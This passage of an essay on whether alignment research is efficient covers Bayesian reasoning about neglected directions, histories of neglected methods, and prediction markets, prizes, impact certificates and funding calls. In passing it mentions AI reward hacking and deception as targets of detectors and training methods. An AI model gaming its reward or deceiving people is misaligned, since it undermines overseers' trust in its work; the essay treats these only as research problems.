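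A test like that of Azoulay and colleagues would measure what newcomers achieve after a dominant person or group leaves a research direction, so it wouldn't rely on opinions. Alignment research has few such events. MIRI's retreat from agent foundations is one, but MIRI left because it had lost hope in its own work, which may have discouraged potential successors. Azoulay and colleagues could learn so much from scientists' deaths because a death doesn't suggest that the direction is unpromising.

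## What does it tell us that nobody is working on a direction?

Researchers can't wait for someone to measure how efficient alignment research is before they decide whether to enter an empty direction. But the emptiness is already evidence, and they can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, to work out how much it should count.

### Counting the empty directions

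In this example, which uses invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 candidate directions are good and 800 are bad. Researchers avoid most of the bad directions, so nobody is working on 760 (95%) of them.

If the field is close to efficient and misses only 2% of the good directions, then 4 of the 764 empty directions are good, and someone who picks an empty direction at random has about a 0.5% chance of picking a good one. If several of the five conditions fail and the field misses 60% of the good directions, then 120 of the 880 empty directions are good, and the chance is 13.6%.

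In general, if g is the share of directions that are good, and u and w are the shares of good and bad ones that nobody works on, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | unworked) = gu / (gu + (1 − g)w)

An empty direction is 26 times as likely to be good when the conditions fail as when they hold. But its chance of being good is still only 13.6%, down from 20% before anyone checked whether it was empty. Emptiness is evidence against a direction whenever the field leaves a smaller share of good directions empty than of bad ones. Failed conditions weaken that evidence but don't turn it into evidence for the direction.

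The fact that nobody is working on a direction would be evidence that it is good only if researchers avoided good directions more than bad ones. Even then the evidence would be weak in this example, because almost all the bad directions are empty too. If researchers missed every good direction, an empty one would still have only a 20.8% chance of being good. The evidence could be strong only if researchers also worked on many of the bad directions. If they worked on half of the bad ones and only a tenth of the good ones, the chance would be 31%.

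A researcher's own opinion of a direction adds to this evidence. Suppose she judges both good and bad directions correctly 80% of the time, and she thinks a direction nobody is working on is good. In the field that misses 60% of good directions, her opinion raises the chance that the direction is good from 13.6% to 39%. In the field that misses 2%, it raises the chance from 0.5% to 2%, so she is almost certainly mistaken. Two people who agree about her ability can therefore disagree about whether she should trust her opinion, if they disagree about how many good directions the field misses.

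They may also mean different things by "good". Researchers in a field might overlook 2% of the directions that would impress their colleagues but 60% of those that would most benefit the public.

### What the first person stands to gain

A direction that is probably bad can still be worth trying. Suppose that another year of work in a busy direction produces 1 unit of value, and that a year in a bad direction produces nothing. If a direction nobody is working on has a 13.6% chance of being good, trying it produces more value on average than joining the busy one, provided the first person's year in a good direction would produce more than 7.3 units. If the chance is 0.5%, that year would have to produce more than 191 units.

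The first people to work on a direction get its best problems, so a yield of seven times the usual amount is quite possible, though 191 times is much harder to believe. Some good directions, like Kitcher's methods that need a critical mass, yield almost nothing to a person working alone. So the chance that a direction is good isn't enough to decide whether one more person should enter it.

Quick feedback reduces the time a researcher loses on a bad direction. If the researcher can recognise a bad direction after three months and spend the other nine in a busy one, a good direction needs to yield only 2.6 units instead of 7.3 to justify exploring. Where feedback is slow, good directions are more likely to be empty, but a newcomer also takes longer to discover a mistake. An empty direction in the alignment of far more capable systems may therefore have a better chance of being good than an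 empty one elsewhere, but a researcher who tries it will lose more time if it is bad.

### Obvious ideas and old tools

Bai Li, a computational linguist, uses market efficiency to choose everyday research topics. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis in Research* (2021), first posted on the blog Lucky's Notes, compares an open problem to a banknote on the ground. Once someone solves the problem and publishes, nobody else can publish the same paper.

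His example is BERT, a language model released in 2018 that set records on the standard tests of language processing. Researchers immediately raced to apply it to every important problem in the field. By mid-2019 they had finished all the straightforward applications.

Li's rule is to distrust an idea if it is relatively obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years or more. An idea is more promising if the tools are only a few months old, if it needs data or resources that nobody else has, or if it combines insights that few people would put together. He also thinks that an outsider who sees a gap has almost certainly misunderstood something, while a specialist in an area that only a handful of people understand will sometimes find a real one.

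Three years without anyone working on an idea is stronger evidence against it in a large field than in a small one. Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance per year of noticing a particular good idea and taking it up. With 1,000 researchers, there is practically no chance that nobody takes it up for three years. With 30, the average per alignment direction if 600 people split evenly among twenty, the chance is 40%. In the example of 1,000 directions, an empty one would then have about a 10% chance of being good, even if no researcher has bad incentives or poor judgement.

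Incentives matter too, as Li's own example of pandemic research shows. He says few people considered a pandemic a serious possibility before 2020, so the work earned little recognition. When COVID-19 arrived, the rewards rose and many researchers took it up, including Li, who helped build a ventilator simulator. He takes this as a sign that gaps close quickly once researchers are rewarded for filling them. That speed is reassuring, but the work would have been most valuable before the rewards rose. Li replies that in 2019 nobody could have known which of countless unpopular subjects would become important.

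### Two methods that waited for decades

In a long reply to Li's essay, one writer argues that research is "very far from being efficient". The writer appears to be Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, because he claims as his own a 1996 paper on error-correcting codes that Neal wrote with David MacKay.

Neal's first example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, which estimates an average over an enormous number of possibilities by moving among them at random and visiting the likelier ones more often. Bayesian statisticians need such averages to work out what their data imply. Physicists published the method in 1953, and a generalisation appeared in *Biometrika*, one of the top statistics journals, in 1970, but Bayesian statisticians didn't start using MCMC until about 1990.

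His other example is codes that add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably, and textbooks long said that practical codes were unlikely to approach that limit. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s. In 1996 Neal and MacKay showed that a slight variation on them came very close to Shannon's limit. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) confirms that people forgot Gallager's codes for several decades and describes them as the most widely used method of their kind.

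Both methods were available for far longer than three years, so people following Li's rule would have avoided them. Neal thinks the coding theorists had no good reason to neglect them. He compares these theorists to astronomers who never point a telescope at Saturn because Venus turned out to be featureless.

Robert and Casella (2008), however, in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, attribute part of the delay to a lack of computing power. The calculation in the 1953 paper ran for fewer than a hundred steps and took four to five hours on the computer at Los Alamos. Most problems that statisticians now solve with MCMC were out of reach at the time, but by the mid-1980s everything needed was available. If this is right, slow computers explain much of the thirty-seven-year delay, and the part that looks like an oversight is closer to five years.

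Neal doubts that anyone thought of using the method for Bayesian inference and then rejected it. But at least one extremely well-informed expert underestimated a closely related method. According to Robert and Casella, the statistician Julian Besag partly rediscovered a form of MCMC in 1974, and the next year wrote that the technique was unlikely to help much outside "binary situations". Anyone who makes the banknote inference is trusting judgements like Besag's, which was wrong even though it was about his own work.

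*From EM to Data Augmentation* (Tanner and Wong, 2011) offers another explanation, which is that problems in physics and statistics had different structures, so it wasn't obvious that a tool for the first would suit the second. Tanner and Wong had a personal stake in this history, because their 1987 paper contained essentially the same ingredients as the one that made MCMC popular three years later. Their paper had less influence, partly because it seemed to apply only to missing data and partly because it required a lot of mathematics.

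According to Costello and Forney's *Channel Coding* (2006), Gallager's codes were neglected for more than thirty years largely because they were too complex for the technology of the time. Researchers in the field changed their minds quickly once they had a result to check. In 1993 three researchers announced a different family, called turbo codes, that came close to Shannon's limit. Many specialists assumed the three had made a 3-decibel error, a factor of two in power. Within a year several laboratories had confirmed the result, and soon afterwards MacKay and another researcher independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's.

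These cases show that good ideas can go unused for decades in fields full of capable people. They don't show how often this happens, because people write histories of neglected ideas that later succeeded and forget the ones that deserved neglect. The cases can persuade us that a field misses more than 2% of its good directions, but we can't use them to estimate whether it misses 10% or 60%.

They also show that a good reason for neglecting an idea can stop applying without anyone noticing. "The computers are too slow" was a sensible reason in 1965, but by 1985 it was a poor one, and people had become used to leaving the idea alone.

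### Should the hypothesis leave finance at all?

Some people object to all of this reasoning because the efficient-market hypothesis is about financial markets. According to *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, a review written almost forty years after Fama's paper, financial economists use the term only for his statement about the prices of securities. A research direction has no price, so strictly speaking the hypothesis doesn't apply to it.

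Rose (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy, made a related complaint about effective altruism in *Eli Rose's Quick takes*. Rose thought people with an idea for a valuable project were too quick to wonder why nobody in the movement had done it already. That habit works reasonably well in the wider world, where many people look for opportunities. In effective altruism, plentiful funding was still new and very few people were able and eager to start projects, so good ideas could easily remain untried.

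A commenter called ChrisL went further and said the hypothesis was irrelevant to such projects. He still called "why hasn't this been done?" a fair question, but he thought it was a mistake to give up on an idea before finding a good answer.

The objection is right that economists' decades of tests on share prices don't support any claim about research. Anyone who calls a research field "efficient" risks claiming a confidence that those tests justify only for the stock market.

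The explanation of why bargains are scarce is easier to apply to research, because it isn't specific to shares. If many informed people can act with little money or effort and keep what they gain, they will take most of the easy gains, whether they trade bonds or publish papers. Whether a particular field meets these conditions is a separate factual question, and Rose's reasons for doubting the comparison, too few people and too little time, are reasons to think this field does not. So the objection shows that the hypothesis can't be invoked as an established law, but the five conditions are still a useful checklist.

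### Checking one direction

A person who finds an empty direction can look for the answer ChrisL wanted in four steps:

1. Search for earlier attempts, including attempts in other fields and under other names.
2. Ask people in the field why they stopped, or why they never started.
3. Name the missing condition that would explain the neglect.
4. Check that it would block this particular direction.

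The search should go beyond the first convenient source. After putting up his light bulbs, Yudkowsky spent $6 on a used academic book about winter depression in case his online search had missed something, and found nothing there either. Even so, he wouldn't have bet at odds far from even that no researcher anywhere had tried more light. In 1980, the important paper on MCMC was in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, which few statisticians had any reason to read.

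Asking insiders matters because people often don't publish failures. In the earlier field of 120 good and 760 bad empty directions, suppose that insiders know of a failed attempt at a third of the bad ones and at none of the good ones. If they have never heard of an attempt at a particular direction, the chance that it's good rises from 13.6% to about 19%. If they do know of one, it's worth asking why it failed. An attempt that failed because the models were too small might work now, but a proof that the direction can't work probably still holds. Polanyi learned only by asking that physicists had considered Lord Rayleigh's experiments and disbelieved them.

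People most often skip the fourth step. Suppose someone proposes a new detector for reward hacking and says nobody has built it because companies don't pay for research that benefits the public. Companies do underpay for such research, but reward hacking wastes their training time and they have staff working on it, so this doesn't explain the gap. The inability to bet against overrated directions doesn't explain it either, because one willing person is enough to start work on an underrated one.

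If slow feedback is the reason nobody works on a direction, neighbouring directions with equally slow feedback should be short of people too. If many people work on them, slow feedback is at best an incomplete explanation.

With MCMC, these steps would have given different answers in 1970 and 1985. A statistician who looked in 1970 would have found the *Biometrika* paper and learned that most interesting problems needed more computing than anyone had, which explained the neglect. In 1985 the same statistician would have found more papers and much faster computers. The old explanation no longer applied, and it would have been reasonable to spend a few months trying the method on a small problem.

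### Too much trust, and too little

The absence of work on a direction is evidence against it only if a reasonable number of academics have considered it and had some reason to take it up. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 people put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into aligning it. He asks whether he should have concluded that there was no productive alignment work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. Hundreds of people have since started working on alignment. This doesn't prove that their work is productive, but it makes the earlier lack of work look much more like inattention than informed rejection.

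Yudkowsky uses the name "modest epistemology" for the habit of assuming that established experts must know better. He introduces it with a story about a friend who rejects the habit but still objected when Yudkowsky called Japan's monetary policy deranged. The friend asked how he could know this, and pointed out that Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing population. The question was fair, as Yudkowsky agreed, and the friend had caught him making bad contrarian claims before. Soon afterwards the Bank of Japan began to create much more money, and the economy grew by 2.3% after a period of decline. Yudkowsky admits that he picked a favourable example, and one good growth figure can't rule out other causes. But the bank's board members didn't earn more if Japan prospered, so their expertise alone was a weak reason to assume that they had got the policy right.

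People can just as easily be too suspicious of a field. Karnofsky, for instance, expected many promising causes to have no major funder and found that nearly all had one. Yudkowsky warns that people can invent an inadequacy argument for almost anything, and the five conditions don't prevent this, because nearly every research field fails at least one of them. A person who wants to believe in a direction can always blame its neglect on short grants, slow feedback or timid colleagues.

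An explanation of why nobody is working on a direction is evidence that the direction is good only if it would be harder to give for a bad one. One way to test this is to write the same kind of explanation for a direction that also has nobody working on it but seems worthless. If "the field neglects this because its results would take ten years" sounds equally convincing for both, it isn't evidence that the first is good. It may correctly explain why nobody could be working on a good direction, but showing that this one is good requires other evidence, such as an argument that the method should work or an early result.

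People who correctly identify a neglected direction can also go wrong by expecting the field to reward them for working on it. Yudkowsky calls this the "free energy fallacy", where free energy means a gain available to anyone who notices it. He imagines a system that is supposed to cook omelettes but does it terribly. A newcomer who makes better omelettes expects to take over, but the people in the system are already competing as hard as they can for something else, and better omelettes don't help in that competition.

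In a research field, people might be competing to publish in prestigious journals rather than to make progress on the problem. The researchers have no spare hours to try a newcomer's method, the journals have many more submissions than they can print, and the grantmakers have a queue of safer applicants. The method may therefore go untried even if everyone sincerely agrees that better results would be good.

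Neal's later experience shows how long this can last. In 1992 he began using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version of MCMC that physicists had invented five years earlier. He showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods, gave talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis. By his account, few other statisticians used it until he wrote a review article in 2010, eighteen years after he started.

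If nobody works on a direction because success there earns no credit, the first person to succeed should expect little credit too. Someone who claims that a direction is neglected and would also make them famous has to explain why none of the many researchers who want to be famous has taken it up. The direction may depend on a tool that appeared last month, or on a skill that hardly anyone has. Without such an explanation, the researcher should plan on funding from someone who wants the result itself, and should expect that persuading other people to use the result will take as much work as finding it.

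## Can prizes and prediction markets supply the missing conditions?

Researchers in a neglected direction need money from someone who wants the result, and people who think a popular direction is overrated have almost no way to profit if they are right. Betting markets, prizes, tradable certificates and calls for proposals are attempts to change this. Each supplies one or two of the five conditions but works well only if some of the others already hold.

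### Betting on scientific claims

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward researchers for being popular rather than right, and proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims. The idea is much older. Around 1651, physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged the schools to a bet of 300 florins. They would divide a few hundred patients by lot, each side would treat half, and they would count the funerals.

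In Hanson's version, a bank sells a pair of contracts for $1. One pays $1 if an agreed judge finds the claim true, and the other pays $1 if the judge finds it false. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one contract will pay. Someone who doubts the claim buys a pair, sells the "true" contract for, say, 32 cents and keeps the "false" one, at a net cost of 68 cents. Anyone can read the 32-cent price as a 32% chance that the claim is true.

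A prediction market lets people bet for or against a claim. Betting against a claim is easier than short-selling a share because the sceptic doesn't have to borrow anything. The market also gives a field a public estimate of the claim's probability, which it normally lacks. Hanson imagines Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1915, offering to bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance he was right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave those odds unchallenged.

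A market could also pay for research. *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson, 1995) reports that one commentator, Arthur Diamond, couldn't see how a donor would distribute money through a market. The original paper gives a hypothetical example. A foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, and subsidises betting on the answer instead of choosing a laboratory to fund. The market puts the chance of a high mass at 4%. One laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, waits for the price to fall to 0.7% and sells its contracts for a profit of $400,000.

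The laboratory pays between 96 and 97.5 cents for each contract and sells it for about 99.3 cents. To pay for the experiment, it needs roughly 16 million contracts, which cost about $15 million. A bet can therefore pay for an experiment only if the market is very large or the price is badly wrong.

Winning bets doesn't guarantee influence either. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, who had an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles and bet with the bookmaker William Hill at odds based on the British weather service's figures. He made about 25 bets a month for six months and won 80% of them. William Hill changed its odds because it was losing money, but the weather service, which lost no money on the bets, still refused to take him seriously.

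### What the replication markets found

The best tests of Hanson's idea came from psychology, where many researchers had begun to suspect that published results were false. For *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets on 44 studies, all from three leading journals, that other teams were about to repeat. All but one of the contracts paid $1 if the new team found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and nothing otherwise. In each of two rounds, 45 to 47 researchers traded. Dreber and colleagues gave each trader $100 to bet with and barred them from betting on replications they were running themselves.

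With so few traders, someone may find nobody to take the other side of a bet. Dreber and colleagues solved this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after each trade. If the price started at 50%, a $10 bet on a study's success raised it to about 55%, and a bet of the full $100 raised it to 82%. The program tends to lose money to people who move the price towards the right answer. A sponsor has to cover that loss, but the program's formula limits it to about $69 on a market that opens at 50%.

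Of the 41 replications that finished in time, 16 succeeded. The final market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of them, or 71%. Predicting that every study would fail would have been right 61% of the time, and the traders' average answer in a survey before the market opened was right 58% of the time. Traders held about as many bets on failure as on success, so researchers were willing to bet against a published finding when it cost no more than betting for it.

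Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. They wrote down each test in advance, collected more data whenever a first attempt failed, and hid the prediction market's prices from the people running the replications. Thirteen results replicated, and the market correctly predicted the outcome for 18 of the 21.

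*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled these two projects with two others, for a total of 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time. Their prices were too high on average, implying a 63% chance of replication when only 49% of the findings replicated. In one project, on 18 economics experiments, the market was right 11 times, no better than assuming every result would replicate.

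Asking people worked nearly as well as having them bet. The pooled surveys were right 66% of the time, and on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments the survey did exactly as well as the market. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* also reports close agreement between market prices and survey forecasts in a later, larger forecasting programme. The most useful finding is therefore that researchers already had well-founded doubts that did not appear in the journals. A funder could learn about most of these doubts from a survey. The traders were betting with Dreber's money, so the trials also don't show whether people would pay to investigate a claim before betting on it.

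All of these bets were settled quickly and definitively. Dreber and colleagues paid the traders about five months after each market closed, according to a yes-or-no rule that everyone knew beforehand. But a bet could be settled while the scientific question was still disputed. In one of Camerer's replications, the team forgot to rearrange a list of music albums between two stages of the experiment, and the original researchers argued that this might have hidden the effect. Their argument did not affect the payout, which depended only on whether the new result was significant.

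Someone also has to run the replication, or traders have nothing to bet on. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, reduced this work by using market prices to help decide which of 41 studies to repeat. But Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, had already pointed out a harder problem: a single event can rarely settle a scientific hypothesis, because opinion usually shifts over years.

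### A bet that takes ten years

Suppose a contract on an alignment method costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the method works, and a researcher thinks the chance of that is 60%. Her expected return is 0.6/0.5 − 1, or 20%. If the contract settles in five months, this is an excellent bet. If it settles in ten years, she would do better to put the money somewhere safe at 5% a year, even if her estimate is right, because she would earn 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

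At the same rate of interest, the confidence that someone needs before buying at 50 cents rises steeply with the wait:

| Time until the contract settles | Belief needed to buy at 50 cents |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 51% |
| 2 years | 55% |
| 5 years | 64% |
| 10 years | 81% |
| 15 years | No belief is strong enough |

The same calculation applies to betting against the method. In a ten-year market, a price of 50 cents could persist even if all traders thought the chance was 75%, or all thought it was 25%, because none of them would have a reason to correct it.

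Hanson's remedy is to let the stakes earn a return. The bank that sells a pair of contracts for $1 can invest the dollar, in a fund of shares for example, and pay the winner whatever the investment is worth at the end. At 5% a year, the winning contract pays $1.63 after ten years. The researcher who paid 50 cents can now expect 98 cents, compared with 81 cents from investing the money herself. The wait no longer makes the bet a losing one, but her expected return is only about 6.9% a year instead of 5%, and she has a 40% chance of losing everything. Hanson accepted that this might be too little to keep people in very long bets.

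But she may not have to wait. Fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them early, and a trader who convinces others within a year can sell at 60 cents and collect the whole 20%. Hanson estimated that the price of a ten-year question would move about as much each day as a share price, which should attract short-term traders. Selling early still depends on other people changing their minds early. Hanson also worried that someone with enough money could keep a price wrong until the traders betting against them gave up, much as impatient clients force arbitrageurs to abandon a good trade.

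A subsidy can raise the reward. With the market maker that Dreber and colleagues used, a trader who correctly believes the true chance is 60% can expect to gain about $2 by moving the price from 50% to 60%. To increase this to $2,000, the sponsor would have to risk losing about $69,000 on that one question. A sponsor could afford this for a few important questions but not for every claim in a field.

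People can't bet on some alignment claims. Hanson thought few people would bet that nuclear war will destroy most of civilisation, since they could hardly expect to collect their winnings. Someone who thinks a popular alignment method will end in catastrophe has the same problem, and has to bet on a smaller, earlier failure instead.

### Who would judge the bet?

Alignment researchers disagree about what counts as success, so a bet on a research direction would need a judge to decide whether it had succeeded. If the judges come from the field, traders will bet on what the field will think in ten years, which may just be what it thinks now. A researcher who believes the field is mistaken would then have little reason to bet.

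Hanson offered several answers. Traders could choose among markets on the same claim with different judges. If a contract costs 70 cents under one panel and 30 cents under another, the difference is a public estimate of how much the panels are likely to disagree. Judges could also be required to bet that their verdict would survive an appeal to an independent group, which would rule much later or with a bigger budget. For suspicious traders, he proposed randomly chosen jurors who had never had a stake in the question and whom the market would train.

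Training a jury is expensive, and most markets on scientific claims would be too small to pay for one. Hanson proposes gambling the market's money, so that a verdict is needed only when there is enough to pay for it. Suppose a market holds $10, a judge costs $5, and the rules cap the judge's fee at a tenth of the money. The bank bets the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, a tenth of the $50 pays the judge. If it loses, every contract becomes worthless and nobody needs a verdict. The average payout is unchanged apart from the fee, but cautious traders would dislike the extra risk.

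These measures protect traders against a lazy or corrupt judge, but they help less with honest disagreement over what the problem is. Two panels could keep giving opposite verdicts, and the prices of bets on those verdicts would only measure how much the panels differ. Hanson suggested that most trading would be on narrower questions linked to the big one. For alignment, one such question might be whether a training method that reduces deception in this year's models will still do so in next year's. People could settle that bet quickly, but the larger disagreement would remain.

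### Prizes for stated problems

A prize supplies profit capture more directly. A funder promises to pay whoever solves a specified problem, so the solver earns money even if no company could sell the result. The funder doesn't need to know in advance who is likely to succeed. Hanson mentions that people often suggest prizes for achievements that can be checked, such as sequencing the human genome.

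In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice gave up on in Wentworth's example. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 awards of $1,000. The organisers were looking for ideas that got past the counterexamples they already knew, so they could choose winners within weeks even though the problem was, and still is, unsolved. The contest shows that a modest sum can get many people to think about a difficult and fairly obscure question, but it is weaker evidence that prizes keep people working on one.

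Entrants in a contest that pays only for a complete solution have to support themselves while they work. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $1 million would win $50,000 on average, but will probably go a year or more without a salary and win nothing. People will therefore prefer prizes for work they can finish in a few evenings, and funders will prefer problems whose solutions are easy to recognise. Paying for partial progress, as the Alignment Research Center did, makes problems that take longer more attractive, but the organisers then have to judge which failed attempts were promising.

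### Selling shares in a result

An impact certificate is meant to solve the entrant's problem by bringing in an investor. Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 to try a neglected direction. A philanthropist has promised to buy successful work later, at a price that reflects the good it did. An investor thinks the project has a 20% chance of producing something for which the philanthropist would pay $200,000. The certificate is worth $40,000 on average, so the investor buys it for $20,000 and the researcher can start. In practice, researchers can sell some of the shares and keep the rest.

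Under this arrangement, called retroactive funding, the philanthropist judges only finished projects, which is easier than predicting which ones will succeed, while investors who know the subject compete to find good projects early. A single investor with an unusual opinion and enough money can fund a research direction that every grantmaker has rejected.

But the investor has to trust the promise. If the philanthropist has only an even chance of still paying when the project finishes, the certificate is worth $20,000 on average and the investor gains nothing by buying it. Waiting also reduces its value, as it does with a bet.

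Investors also can't use certificates to bet against a project. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $200,000 of good or $300,000 of harm. On average it does $50,000 of harm, but its certificate is worth $100,000 to an investor, who profits if the project does good and pays nothing if it does harm. The philanthropist could refuse to buy from projects that were reckless from the start, but would then have to judge the risks each project took as well as its result. This matters for alignment work that might also make AI systems more dangerous.

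Manifund's founders set it up to create these markets, and it has tried them several times. In its early rounds, investors mostly bought shares in small forecasting projects. In a 2024 round connected with Scott Alexander's grants programme, investors could choose among more than fifty proposals on subjects ranging from alignment to the law on chickens. Five funders, including SFF, planned to reward the successful projects a year later.

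*What happened to impact markets?*, a retrospective by one of the platform's builders, reports that the plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". People who can judge an early project as well as a good start-up investor are scarce, and organising the rounds took too much effort for the sums involved. The organisers also had nothing to do for the six months that the first round's projects ran, and they turned to more conventional ways of giving money away. When the author later offered a conference session on the future of impact markets, nobody signed up.

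A reader of the retrospective objected that most of the rewarded work would have happened anyway, and that an uncertain reward is a poor incentive. The reader suggested limiting a market to the graduates of one fellowship. The author thought this reasonable but noted that at some point such a market becomes an ordinary prize.

The retrospective still describes impact markets as the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and the trials were too small to refute that. A market with millions of dollars to pay out could support specialists who search full-time for neglected projects. In the meantime, the retrospective recommends a simpler route, in which founders start ordinary companies, philanthropic funds invest in them, and other philanthropists pay for the results. Company law already settles who owns what, but it doesn't supply a customer, so a research direction whose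 benefits go to the public would still depend on a philanthropist's promise to buy the results.

The retrospective also predicts that the final buyer of impact will probably be God or an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could pay investors in alignment research only if someone had already solved alignment.

### Asking for work on a named gap

Most funders who want to fill a gap decide for themselves what is missing, announce it and pay researchers in advance, rather than build a market. This lowers the cost of acting and removes the wait for a reward, but funders who misjudge the gap can't learn of their mistake from a price.

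The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened a large call of this kind in July 2025. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding from a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each if they receive all of it. Some could also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

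The call brought in people who would not normally count as alignment researchers. Two of the winners, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and they are applying that work to the control of AI systems. Another pair, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. People like these may have had useful ideas before the call but no easy way to act on them.

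One objection is that a funder's list of gaps will reflect what its staff already think about. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Our priority research areas* that some areas get more detail largely because its staff and collaborators have worked on them. To address this, it accepts proposals on any subject that bears on its two broad goals, preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them. An applicant can therefore propose work on a gap the institute has missed, but still has to persuade its reviewers.

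Those reviewers may share the opinions of the people they are judging. One of the three projects the institute highlighted belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). He may have had no say in the award, but a small field often has to draw its advisers and applicants from the same group of people. The board also includes specialists in cryptography, neuroscience and other subjects, which should help, since they have less reason to protect any one approach to alignment.

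A funding call also fills a gap only while the money lasts. The February announcement promised a second round in the summer, but a later notice in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. At least 700 applicants missed out in the first round, and any who spent the spring preparing a better proposal for the second were relying on a promise, as investors in impact certificates do.

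### Could AI systems do the betting?

Informed betting is expensive mainly because experts' time is expensive. A trader in Dreber's markets could expect about $2 for correctly moving a price from 50% to 60%. That $2 buys 48 seconds of thought at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, or half an hour at the $4 an hour that their AI agents cost to run. If the agents forecast well, a sponsor could therefore get careful forecasts on a thousand small questions with a subsidy too small to be worth any expert's time.

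Some evidence suggests that machines can predict which studies will replicate. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on data from four replication projects. The models' predictions were correct about 70% of the time, and 71% in a further test on new replications, similar to the record of prediction markets. These models are far simpler than current AI systems, which can read the whole paper. The Manifund retrospective also expresses hope that language models will make it cheaper to price unusual assets such as impact certificates.

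Forecasts made with AI models may not be independent. If a thousand traders all consult the same model, the price reflects one opinion. A model that learned about alignment from the field's own papers may also repeat the field's mistakes, including its reasons for ignoring a research direction. A market needs some traders who know something the model doesn't, and they will make money more easily if everyone else relies on the model.

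Altmejd's models could also learn from dozens of replications with known outcomes. Alignment has no such record for systems far more capable than people, so AI forecasters are likely to help first with questions that can be answered within months, such as whether a detector for reward hacking will still work on the next version of a model.
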